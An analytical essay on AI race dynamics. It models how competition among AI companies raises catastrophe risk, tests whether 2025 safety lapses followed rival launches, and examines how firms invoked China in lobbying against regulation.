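In this model, a catastrophe at any company ruins all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a large commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a company's chances of winning. A one-year head start over a competitor makes a company's odds 2.5 times that competitor's. A slower pace usually reduces the danger because safety researchers have more time to learn before the most dangerous systems exist.

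Suppose that one more month of delay by every company would reduce the total hazard by V. (Gan uses a cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).) If only one of N companies waits, the hazard falls by just V/N. That company gives up r, the benefit of getting its reward a month sooner, and it also becomes less likely to win the prize. The second cost is κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ is how much an early finish improves a company's odds and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. A company that decides alone will therefore wait only if

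V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If all the companies wait together, the hazard falls by the full V and no company falls behind the others, so waiting is worthwhile if V ≥ r. With Gan's numbers, a company acting alone would wait a month only if that reduced the hazard by at least 0.083. Companies acting together would wait for a reduction of 0.0025, about one thirty-third as much.

The formula also shows why companies race harder when there are more of them. With each additional company, any one company can remove a smaller share of the total danger by waiting, and it has one more competitor to take the prize from. Two companies use 11 percent of their computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three companies, those figures rise to 50 percent and 75 percent, and with four, to 95 percent and 81 percent.

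This result assumes that adding a company doesn't increase the total danger at a given speed. If each company instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, companies may race less hard once there are more than three of them. Total risk still rose with each company Gan added, up to five.

| Three companies | Computing power spent on safety | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All race | 5% | 75.0% |
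| All race, but must do more safety research | 25% | 53.6% |
| One nearly stops capability research, two race | 5% | 57% |
| Common limit, delaying the finish by at most 12 months | 5% | 47% |
| Common limit | 5% | 5.8% |
| Common limit and more safety research | 25% | 4.1% |

Requiring every company to use five times as much computing power for safety lowers the risk only to 53.6 percent, because the companies respond by raising the share they use for capability from 50 to 75 percent, which is all they have left. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit the speed of development, will not slow the race.

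The common limit works so well because it almost stops development. With 5 percent devoted to safety, the companies would put 0.06 percent of their computing power into capability research and take 69 months to finish instead of 18. Companies and governments seem unlikely to agree to that. The 12-month version is closer to what people usually mean by a pause.

In the model, one company can reduce the risk substantially by pausing alone, contrary to the argument that this achieves nothing. If one of the three nearly stops, the others slow from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is only 27 percent of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. With a smaller prize, however, competitors would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

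These percentages follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI, and chose the strength of the competition so that three companies would spend half their computing power on capability. The model assumes that companies race that hard, so it can't show that real ones do. The direction of the results is more trustworthy than their size, which depends on the assumed risk. If the risk from racing is 25 percent instead of 75, the common limit lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points compared with 69 in the main case.

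### Whether an agreement needs China

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument often heard in discussions of AI safety, that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. Thompson points out that people in the AI industry often make this argument just after admitting that they aren't experts on China.

Recent events make China's refusal less certain. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that President Trump, after meeting President Xi Jinping in November 2026, said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Days earlier, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal had warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. But the journal didn't call for a slowdown, China's published account of the meeting gives little detail, and Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely. Chinese leaders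 may be willing to discuss limits, but there is little sign that Chinese companies are preparing for any.

Gan's model leaves out foreign competitors, so it doesn't directly cover an agreement that excludes China. Its hazard formula can still give a rough estimate if one of the three companies is treated as Chinese and outside the agreement. If the two American companies accept the common limit and the Chinese one keeps spending 50 percent of its computing power on capability, the total hazard would be about 0.50, which means a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. If the Chinese company raced as fast as it could, the chance would be about 45 percent. An agreement without China would then reduce the risk roughly half as much as a complete one could, and more than restraint by a single company would.

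That calculation assumes that the Chinese company is level with the American ones. The full common limit would add 51 months to the race, so a Chinese company less than a year behind would overtake the American ones long before the delay ended. The American companies could still agree to a delay shorter than their lead. In Gan's model, a common delay of up to 12 months lowers the risk from 75 to 47 percent, although this leaves out any danger from the Chinese company's own work.

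On this reasoning, China limits how long American companies could safely wait, but a lead of several months still gives them time for more testing. At present, if one company used that time alone, its American competitors would pass it before China did.

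## What launch dates can and cannot show

Launch dates do not link the safety lapses of 2025 to competition with China or to rivalry among American companies. Of seven launches that involved a lapse, one came within seven days after a major release by an American competitor, and none came within seven days after a major Chinese release. Chance alone would have produced about two launches in the first group and one in the second. A longer window changes the counts, but neither rises above the number expected by chance. However, counting dates is a weak method because it would miss most real causes.

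### The major releases of 2025

A count of major releases needs a rule, because the term is vague enough that anyone could pick the launches that fit a theory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, combines many benchmark results into a single score and gives DeepSeek's R1 about 139. Since R1 was good enough to worry OpenAI, one reasonable rule is to include every American or Chinese model released in 2025 that scored at least as high.

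Each model's launch date is the first day the public could use it. Models that one company launched on the same day count as one release, and updates count as releases if Epoch AI scored them separately. Versions that only run an existing model for longer, such as GPT-5 Pro, don't count. Epoch AI also keeps a list of "notable" models, but a model can qualify through "historical relevance", which is more open to dispute than a score.

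| Month | American releases | Chinese releases | Launches with a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 31: o3-mini (OpenAI) | 20: R1 (DeepSeek) | |
| February | 19: Grok 3 mini (xAI); 24: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | | 2: deep research (OpenAI) |
| March | 25: Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | | 25: Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
| April | 16: o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI); 17: Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 29: Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 14: GPT-4.1; 16: o3; 24: GPT-4o update (all OpenAI) |
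| May | 6: Gemini 2.5 Pro update; 20: Gemini 2.5 Flash update (both Google); 22: Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 28: R1 update (DeepSeek) | |
| June | 5: Gemini 2.5 Pro update (Google) | | |
| July | 9: Grok 4 (xAI) | 11: Kimi K2 (Moonshot); 22: Qwen3-Coder; 25: Qwen3 Thinking (both Alibaba) | 9: Grok 4 (xAI) |
| August | 5: gpt-oss (OpenAI); 5: Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic); 7: GPT-5 (OpenAI) | | |
| September | 25: Gemini 2.5 Flash update (Google); 29: Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 5: Qwen3-Max (Alibaba); 29: V3.2-Exp (DeepSeek) | |
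| October | 15: Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | | |
| November | 13: GPT-5.1 (OpenAI); 18: Gemini 3 Pro (Google); 24: Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 6: Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | |
| December | 11: GPT-5.2 (OpenAI); 17: Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 1: V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 11: GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) |

That makes 22 American releases (eight from Google, six each from OpenAI and Anthropic, two from xAI) and 10 Chinese ones. Meta is not included because Llama 4 scored well below R1. A later Epoch AI table also puts two Zhipu models above 139, GLM-4.6 (30 September) and GLM-4.7 (22 December), but neither came out shortly before a lapse.

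The last column lists only launches, so it omits lapses such as xAI's missed deadline for its safety policy. Including GPT-4.1 is debatable, since OpenAI had a written basis for not publishing a report on it.

### How soon each lapse followed a release

A company doesn't need to respond to its own launches, so the American column below counts only other companies' releases.

| Lapse | Latest release by an American competitor | Latest Chinese release |
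|---|---|---|
| Deep research, 2 February | None had scored as high as R1 | R1, 13 days earlier |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 29 days | R1, 64 days |
| GPT-4.1, 14 April | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20 days | R1, 84 days |
| o3, 16 April | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22 days | R1, 86 days |
| GPT-4o update, 24 April | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7 days | R1, 94 days |
| Grok 4, 9 July | Gemini 2.5 Pro update, 34 days | R1 update, 42 days |
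| GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December | Claude Opus 4.5, 17 days | V3.2, 10 days |

The only match within seven days is the GPT-4o update, which is one of the launches least likely to have been a response to a competitor's, because OpenAI didn't plan to announce it. The two launches with the best evidence of a competitor's influence fall outside the window. Deep research came 13 days after R1, and GPT-5.2 came 23 days after Gemini 3.

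Published accounts of Altman's code red memo name Google and other American companies, but the dates alone could make a persuasive case that GPT-5.2 was a response to DeepSeek. Altman declared the code red on 1 December, the day DeepSeek released V3.2, and extending the window to 14 days brings in GPT-5.2's launch.

### How many matches chance would produce

Suppose competitors make *n* releases on random days of the year. The chance that a given day falls within seven days after a particular release is 7/365, so the chance that it falls within seven days after at least one of them is

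1 − (1 − 7/365)^n

Even if every company ignored its competitors, about 18 percent of safety lapses would fall within a week after a release by chance in a year with 10 releases, 32 percent with 20 and 54 percent with 40. A list can easily reach 40 releases if it includes small models and new tools.

For the 10 Chinese releases in the table, the chance that a lapse would match a release by coincidence is 18 percent. For American releases, the chance depends on which company had the lapse, because each company's competitors made a different number of releases. It is 27 percent for OpenAI, whose American competitors made 16 releases, 24 percent for Google, whose competitors made 14, and 32 percent for xAI, whose competitors made 20. Adding up these chances for the seven lapses gives the number of matches to expect by coincidence.

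| Window | Lapses after an American competitor's release | Expected by chance | Lapses after a Chinese release | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 14 days | 1 | 3.3 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 30 days | 5 | 5.3 | 2 | 4.0 |

Five of the seven lapses came within 30 days after an American competitor's release, and two came within 30 days after a Chinese one. The American count is not good evidence for domestic rivalry, because 5.3 would be expected by chance. American companies released more models, so most dates in 2025 fell soon after an American launch.

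Companies don't choose launch dates at random, but this matters little for the seven-day figures. In the actual calendar, 66 days of 2025, also 18 percent of the year, fell within seven days after one of the ten Chinese releases.

The choice of rule matters more. If the minimum score were 132 instead of 139, the list would include Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, which came out five days before deep research, and an update of DeepSeek's V3, which came out one day before Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Chinese count would rise from zero to two, compared with 1.6 expected by chance, and the American count would stay at one. But DeepSeek's update can hardly have led Google to decide, within a day, to launch Gemini 2.5 Pro and to omit the model card.

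The choice of date can have a similar effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's experimental version is dated 25 March and its preview version 9 April, and Epoch AI dates the model to 31 March in another list. Starting from 9 April would make GPT-4.1 and o3 seven-day matches and raise the American count from one to three. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of open-weight releases, recommends recording four dates for each model: when the developer announced it, when people could first use it online, when the weights came out, and when a particular group could run it. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, the dates for online use and the weights were eleven days apart.

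### What a single match is worth

A match is evidence of a trigger only to the extent that triggers produce matches more often than chance does. To update a prior belief, one multiplies the odds that a competitor's release triggered the lapse by

P(match, if the release was a trigger) / P(match, if it was not)

For illustration, say a true trigger produces a match 80 percent of the time. If competitors made 40 releases, a match multiplies the odds that the trigger is real by 0.80/0.54, or about 1.5. If competitors made 10 releases, a match multiplies those odds by about 4.5. Someone who first thought the trigger 25 percent likely (odds of one to three) would end at 33 percent in the first case and 60 percent in the second.

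By this reasoning, a Chinese match is stronger evidence than an American one because Chinese releases were rarer. But the 80 percent figure is an assumption, and probably too high. R1 and Gemini 3 are the most likely triggers among these cases, and neither produced a match within seven days. If a true trigger produced a match only 20 percent of the time, a match with one of 10 releases would barely change the odds, multiplying them by about 1.1.

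A longer window would catch more slow responses, but also more coincidences. An OpenAI launch on a random day would have an 89 percent chance of coming within 30 days after a release by an American or Chinese competitor.

Economists have the same problem with share prices, even though prices change by the second. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, measured the reaction to R1 from 24 to 27 January because that was when prices mainly moved, several days after the release. He calls the exact boundaries of his windows "somewhat arbitrary" and doesn't treat the falls in share prices as estimates of R1's effect, since companies were also reporting earnings that week.

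### What the count can miss

Seven lapses are too few to reveal a moderate effect. At least four would have to match a Chinese release for the count to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If Chinese releases had triggered two of the lapses, and each trigger had an 80 percent chance of producing a match, the count would reach four only about 15 percent of the time.

The lapses aren't independent either. Five of the seven are OpenAI's, and two of those involved GPT-4.1 and o3, which came out two days apart in April, so a single rival release a few days earlier could have been matched to both. The list also depends on which lapses journalists and researchers noticed. Google made Gemini 2.0 Flash generally available without a model card on 5 February, five days after OpenAI released o3-mini. Adding that case would double the count of lapses matched to American releases.

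Launches also cluster for reasons unrelated to one company responding to another. On 5 August 2025, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI announced new models within 24 hours. Every's *Vibe Check* said it was hard not to suspect that they were "stepping on each other's toes on purpose". *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar cluster around Lunar New Year 2026, when Chinese developers released models together because each expected the others to. It says several Western releases "followed in quick succession", but by Epoch AI's dates, two of the three it names, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, came out on 5 February, before Zhipu's GLM-5 on 11 February and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 on 16 February.

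Companies set some launch dates long in advance. Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash on 20 May 2025, during its annual developer conference, and Anthropic released Claude 4 two days later. Counting every launch within seven days of a rival's as a response would make Claude 4 a response to Google, though S&P Global (2025) called its debut "long-anticipated".

Companies can also respond to a competitor's launch before it happens, because plans leak or the competitor announces them. Axios reported that at the launch of Grok 4, xAI promised a coding model in August, an agent in September and a video model in October. A competitor could have launched ahead of any of these, and an analysis that counts only launches on or after xAI's release date would miss that response.

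Five of the seven lapses came in the week before a competitor's release. GPT-4.1 and o3 preceded Gemini 2.5 Flash, the GPT-4o update preceded Qwen3, Grok 4 preceded Kimi K2, and GPT-5.2 preceded Gemini 3 Flash. If the timing were random, the expected number would be 2.8, and five or more would occur about one time in ten. The companies may have hurried to launch first. But this is only one of several comparisons that could be made with these dates, and nobody has reported, for example, that xAI knew when Kimi K2 was coming.

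A company may release a model in response to several competitors at once. Fortune's *GPT-5 is finally here* (2025) set that model against Google, Meta, American start-ups and DeepSeek. Evans, in *10 August*, explained gpt-oss as a response first to Meta's open models and then to a wave of Chinese ones. In such cases, the most recent rival release need not be the most important. GPT-5.2 followed Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 within 30 days, and the dates can't show how much each one influenced its release.

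The most serious gap in a study of launch dates is that it can miss gradual pressure. A manager who sees competitors improve every month may cut testing permanently, without waiting for a particular launch. Investors seem to respond to AI progress in a somewhat similar way. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) ranked companies by how closely their share prices followed growth in AI use. The most exposed fifth earned 0.60 percent a week more than the least exposed fifth. The difference was still 0.34 percent after excluding weeks in which leading developers released models. Share prices aren't safety decisions, but the result shows how much a study limited to release dates can leave out.

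Usage data give a little evidence of where slow pressure came from. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use many companies' models, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 64 percent of usage in January 2025 and 62 percent a year later, by Taboga's estimates. Their share then fell to 23 percent by July 2026. So these companies lost hardly any share there to Chinese or other open-weight models in 2025, although they may have feared the losses that came later. OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI usage, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

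American competitors were also closer in ability. Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by at least four months since 2023, and by seven on average. It also finds that no model since GPT-4 has held the top score for much more than three months. A leading model was therefore likely to be overtaken by another American model, possibly from the same company, before a Chinese one caught up. This suggests that the steady pressure on leading companies came more from American rivals than from Chinese ones, but it doesn't show that the pressure weakened their safety work. The comparison also leaves out price, on which DeepSeek competed hardest.

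### Why a change of schedule is better evidence

A launch date records what a company did, but a causal claim also depends on what it would have done otherwise. The company's earlier schedule at least partly shows that. A 14-day window would count o3-mini as a response to R1, although Altman had forecast almost the same date before R1 came out. GPT-5.2's schedule does suggest a response to competition, since The Verge reported that OpenAI had originally planned the launch for later in December and moved it to an earlier date.

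Public evidence that a company changed a launch date can be much stronger than the absence of such evidence. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that this evidence appears 30 percent of the time when a competitor's release hurried the launch, and 3 percent of the time when it had no influence, since companies also move dates for their own reasons. Finding the evidence would then multiply by 10 the odds that the competitor's release hurried the launch. Not finding it would multiply those odds by only about 0.7, so a company's silence about its plans is weak evidence that the competitor had no influence.

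Even a documented change in a launch date doesn't establish that safety work suffered. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Anthropic and Google launched new models within days. Some commentators suspected that American developers hold finished models in reserve to release when a competitor launches, though Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this. If they do, a competitor's release could bring a launch forward by weeks without shortening safety testing.

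Linking a safety lapse to a competitor's release would require the company's safety plans from before and after that release, with a test or report missing from the later plan. No company has published both plans for any of the seven launches. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's testers, who said they had less than a week to test o3, but they compared that with the months they had for GPT-4, not with an earlier plan for o3.

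## What companies say about China, to whom, and its effect on law

American AI companies talked about China mostly when they wanted something from the government. The competitors that company managers are known to have worried about were mostly American, and no company is known to have publicly blamed China for any of the seven lapses of 2025. Warnings about China also don't predict how careful a company is, since Anthropic, which warns about China as strongly as anyone, has the best safety grades. The warnings may still have weakened safety practice indirectly by helping to block binding rules. But opponents of regulation also had other reasons, the argument about China sometimes failed, and a law requiring safety reports would have prevented only some of the lapses.

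### What three companies told the White House

An executive order of 23 January 2025 made America's "global dominance" in AI official policy. The Trump administration then invited proposals for its AI Action Plan, a national AI strategy. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replied in March, and they cited China in support of quite different proposals.

OpenAI (2025) referred to China, the PRC (People's Republic of China) or the CCP 36 times in 15 pages, and mentioned China in all five of its policy areas. It wrote that DeepSeek showed that America's lead was "not wide" and was narrowing. It cited China in arguing for more data centres, wider government use of AI, and export rules that would spread American AI abroad. On copyright, it argued that if Chinese developers could train on any data and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over."

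OpenAI also argued that state AI laws benefit China, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would protect participating companies from state rules on the security of frontier models, and gave California's SB 1047 as an example of such a rule. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. OpenAI didn't mention any American competitors.

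Anthropic (2025) mentioned China only a few times, and used it to argue for more oversight. It reported that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic concluded that the government should be able to test any powerful model quickly, whether foreign or American. It added that if the evidence showed critical risks to national security, developers "should be required" to test for them. It also wanted tighter controls on the chips that American companies sell to China.

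Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) mentions a "global AI competition" but names China only in a passage about patents. Yet Google, like OpenAI, wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. It argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow development, and a company would have that reason to object even if China had no AI industry.

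Google also described model cards and technical reports as "already an industry norm." It wanted the government to encourage them but oppose disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets, help competitors copy products or show adversaries how to get around safeguards. Google sent these recommendations on 13 March and, twelve days later, released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

### What they told staff, and what they blamed for lapses

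The best-known internal messages are very different. Sergey Brin's memo to the Gemini team named no country in the parts journalists have quoted, and accounts of Sam Altman's code red in December mention Google and other American companies. In a pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar argument in public about democracies and China, but the pitch was about companies in general, which would include OpenAI and Google.

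The contrast isn't complete, because OpenAI also declared an internal code red over DeepSeek in early 2025. Few internal messages are public, and journalists chose which passages to print.

Even so, Altman was warning about China more than seven years before DeepSeek released R1. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 he told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2017, OpenAI had no chatbot to sell and DeepSeek did not exist.

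No company mentioned China when explaining a particular lapse in 2025. OpenAI and Google generally said that a report wasn't required, or wasn't required yet, and xAI didn't answer when asked about Grok 4. The nearest exception is Altman's promise after R1 to bring releases forward, but he was announcing products and said nothing about doing less testing.

This silence is only weak evidence that China had no effect. A company that blamed China for a missing report would have to admit that the report should have existed, and OpenAI and Google mostly denied doing anything wrong. Still, the claim that China made companies weaken their safety practice rests on general arguments about the race, not on any company's account of its own conduct.

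### Warnings about China and safety grades

If fear of China made companies careless, one might expect the companies that talk about China most to have the worst safety records. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 grades are a rough test of this.

| Company | What it said about China | What it wanted from government | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A powerful AI built in China could threaten democracies | Tighter chip controls, government testing of models | C+ (2.64) |
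| OpenAI | China is close behind and benefits from American rules | Relief from state laws, freer use of copyrighted data, more data centres | C (2.10) |
| Google | Almost nothing, apart from a passage on patents | Relief from state laws, looser export rules | C- (1.76) |
| Meta | Funded a group whose advertisements warned of a race with China | No patchwork of state laws | D (1.06) |

Companies that warned about China didn't consistently get better or worse safety grades. Anthropic and Meta both did so, but Anthropic ranked first among the American companies and Meta ranked last. Google, which said much less about China than either, ranked between them. xAI is hard to place because Elon Musk's best-documented lobbying, against a federal testing scheme in 2026, isn't known to have relied on arguments about China.

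Anthropic has warned about China in strong terms. In Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*, Amodei describes DeepSeek as "beholden to an authoritarian government" that has violated human rights and would be less restrained if it caught up. Anthropic used this fear to argue for restrictions on Chinese companies, while OpenAI used a similar one to argue for fewer restrictions on American companies. Each request suited the company that made it. Chip controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors with little harm to Anthropic, and relief from state laws would save OpenAI work.

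The policies a company wants on China may therefore be a better guide to its attitude to safety than how often it mentions the country. Four companies are too few to establish this. The comparison also can't show how careful Anthropic would have been if it had worried less about China. In February 2026, Anthropic decided to delay dangerous models only while it has a significant lead, which suggests that even the highest-graded company makes its precautions depend on competition.

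### Whether the race is mainly American

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim question whether China is in the race that American companies describe. If they are right, the race to build AGI is mainly among American companies. Their 2026 paper traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to win contracts and resist regulation. Liu sets out much of the argument in Transformer, which Hashim edits.

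Part of their evidence comes from Chinese government publications. The government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It also hasn't tried to pool the country's computing power, a step that Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI.

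Funding also suggests that China is not racing to build AGI. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that say they want to build it, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI, and think an AI would have to interact with the physical world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes more cautiously that China does not "yet" appear bent on racing to superintelligence. It warns that an American attempt to get there first could provoke China to race too, and lead both countries to neglect safety.

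This is a good argument against assuming that the Chinese government is pursuing AGI as OpenAI is, but it is less convincing as an account of what American companies had to fear. DeepSeek overtook ChatGPT in Apple's download charts without the help of a national plan for AGI, and it built R1 with far less funding than OpenAI had. A Chinese company that only wants to sell cheap, useful models can still put pressure on an American company's prices and launch dates. Government plans are also weak evidence of private companies' ambitions, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

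The argument is stronger for the most capable models, where an American company is more likely to lose the lead to another American company than to a Chinese one. So someone at OpenAI who wanted to reach AGI first would have had to watch Google and Anthropic most closely, even if citing DeepSeek was more persuasive in Washington.

### Why the warnings may be sincere

Chinese models have come close enough to make fear of losing reasonable. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reports that in 2026 the Commerce Department judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models. That is a thin margin to anyone who thinks the first country to build very powerful AI could dominate the others. Amodei evidently thinks something like this. Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China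 if we want to prevail."

Officials also seem to have been sincere in their concern about China. Transformer cites Axios reporters who found that every background conversation with President Biden's senior staff "came back to China". These officials weren't looking for an excuse to deregulate, as Biden's administration both restricted chip sales to China and required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Fear of China therefore doesn't always lead a government to weaken its rules.

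People also naturally mention different competitors to different audiences. The White House had asked how America could stay ahead, so an answer about Google taking users from ChatGPT would have been off topic, as would a long discussion of the Chinese Communist Party in a memo about improving ChatGPT. OpenAI's managers could have sincerely worried about both Google and China, and the difference in wording doesn't show that they misled anyone.

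People can sincerely believe an argument and still use it to justify something they wanted anyway. The argument about China invites suspicion because it has been used on so many issues. In 2018, after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies, has found the same argument in fights over antitrust and privacy law. Samm Sacks, who studies China at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

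### The Biden order and the AI Action Plan

Sacks's remark is an exaggeration, at least for AI safety rules. Competition with China could have weakened safety practice indirectly only if the argument about China changed what became law, and that is hard to show.

Biden's 2023 executive order was the main federal rule on AI safety. It required companies to share safety test results with the government, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he replaced it with the order that led to the Action Plan.

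DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said soon afterwards that R1 showed Trump was right. He argued that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. R1 can't have been the reason for revoking the order, because Trump had decided to do so before anyone in Washington had tried the model. He also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders that day, most of which had nothing to do with AI. A general wish to beat China may have contributed, since the replacement order referred to dominance, but Trump would very probably have revoked Biden's order anyway.

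Keeping Biden's executive order would not have prevented the late reports of 2025, because it required companies to give their test results to the government, not to the public. Officials might have known whether Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous capabilities before launching it, which outsiders still don't know. The revocation may also have led managers to expect fewer consequences for breaking promises, but it would have had that effect whether Trump's motive was competition with China or dislike of Biden.

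The Action Plan, titled "Winning the AI Race", followed in late July 2025. Its first line describes a race for global dominance, and its proposals include removing regulatory barriers and discouraging states from regulating AI. China was important to the plan, which was entirely about international competition. But six of the seven launches that involved a lapse had already happened, so the plan can't explain the lapses in those six.

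The plan did support safety testing. Anthropic welcomed this in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* but still wanted standards for what developers must disclose. The plan may have done more harm to safety efforts in China. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when it came out, and a Chinese participant at a meeting there said its opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails.

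### Attempts to block state laws

The argument about China was most prominent in the campaign against state laws. In 2024, before R1 was released, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI." Newsom vetoed the bill, but opponents had other complaints about it, including the legal liability it would create, so the veto alone doesn't show that concern about China persuaded him.

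In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. Abiri recounts that supporters said America would lose to China without it. Lawfare quotes an advertisement that said "we can't let China get the upper hand" and a lobbyist who said that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow America down. Congress did not enact the moratorium, so invoking China was not enough to get it passed, even with the House already in favour and DeepSeek still fresh in people's minds.

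The campaign continued that August, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund called Leading the Future. The fund raised more than $100 million and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override state AI laws, in a framework that AGORA lists as *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. The proposal had not become law by July.

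In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower California law, SB 53. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish their safety policies, and a report when they release a new frontier model. The moratorium would have hindered this law. Opponents could therefore cite competition with China against the rule that most directly addresses missing safety reports, but California still adopted it.

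In a March 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI said that state laws helped China, but it later changed its position on them. In 2026, Axios reports, OpenAI and Anthropic supported an Illinois bill that would require safety reports, as laws in California and New York do. Chris Lehane, who had signed the 2025 letter, praised "reverse federalism", in which large states create a national standard by passing similar laws. He also suggested that China could take part in a global system for governing AI.

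In the meantime, state laws had become more alike and, in California's case, less demanding than SB 1047, while Chinese companies had not become weaker competitors. This suggests that OpenAI had objected mainly to having to comply with many different or burdensome laws, and that China was an added argument. OpenAI might reply that it was consistent, because uniform rules would burden American companies less in their competition with China. Even so, it could evidently accept a binding duty to publish safety reports without expecting to lose that competition.

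### The testing order and the accord of 2026

The clearest case of a president being influenced by the argument about China came in May 2026. Trump was due to sign an order that would let AI companies give the government early access to their most advanced models, up to 90 days before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the draft explicitly stated that this was voluntary and that the order did not authorise any licensing of models. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already on their way to Washington, the White House called off the signing. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead".

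Trump gave China as the reason for his decision on the day he made it, which is close to the kind of evidence that is missing for the companies' lapses. David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had telephoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into compulsory licensing, slow American companies down and give China the lead.

The White House may have postponed the signing for other reasons. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quotes people who said that several chief executives could not attend. Neither reason would sound as good in public as protecting a lead over China. The White House released a version of the order on 2 June, twelve days after cancelling the ceremony, so even if China was the decisive reason, it delayed a voluntary scheme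 by less than two weeks.

Rivalry between American companies was also part of the dispute. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Musk and Zuckerberg also called Trump to object, while Anthropic and OpenAI had signaled support for the scheme. Two months later, Musk's xAI and Zuckerberg's Meta had the lowest safety grades of any American company. The calls show that the companies disagreed about what competition with China required, though they don't prove that Musk and Zuckerberg wanted to be careless.

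The 90-day wait would have affected competition among American companies more than competition with China. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that a company taking part would launch later than one that stayed out. The Commerce Department estimated that DeepSeek was eight months behind. If that was right, an American company that waited three months would still launch its model about five months before DeepSeek could match it. But an equally advanced American competitor that did not wait would have a three-month lead over the company that did.

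Voters did not force the government to choose speed either. Seventy-nine percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release, according to a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules. More than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had urged him that week to require such tests. The argument about China helped one side of a divided coalition, and its influence depended partly on who spoke to the president last.

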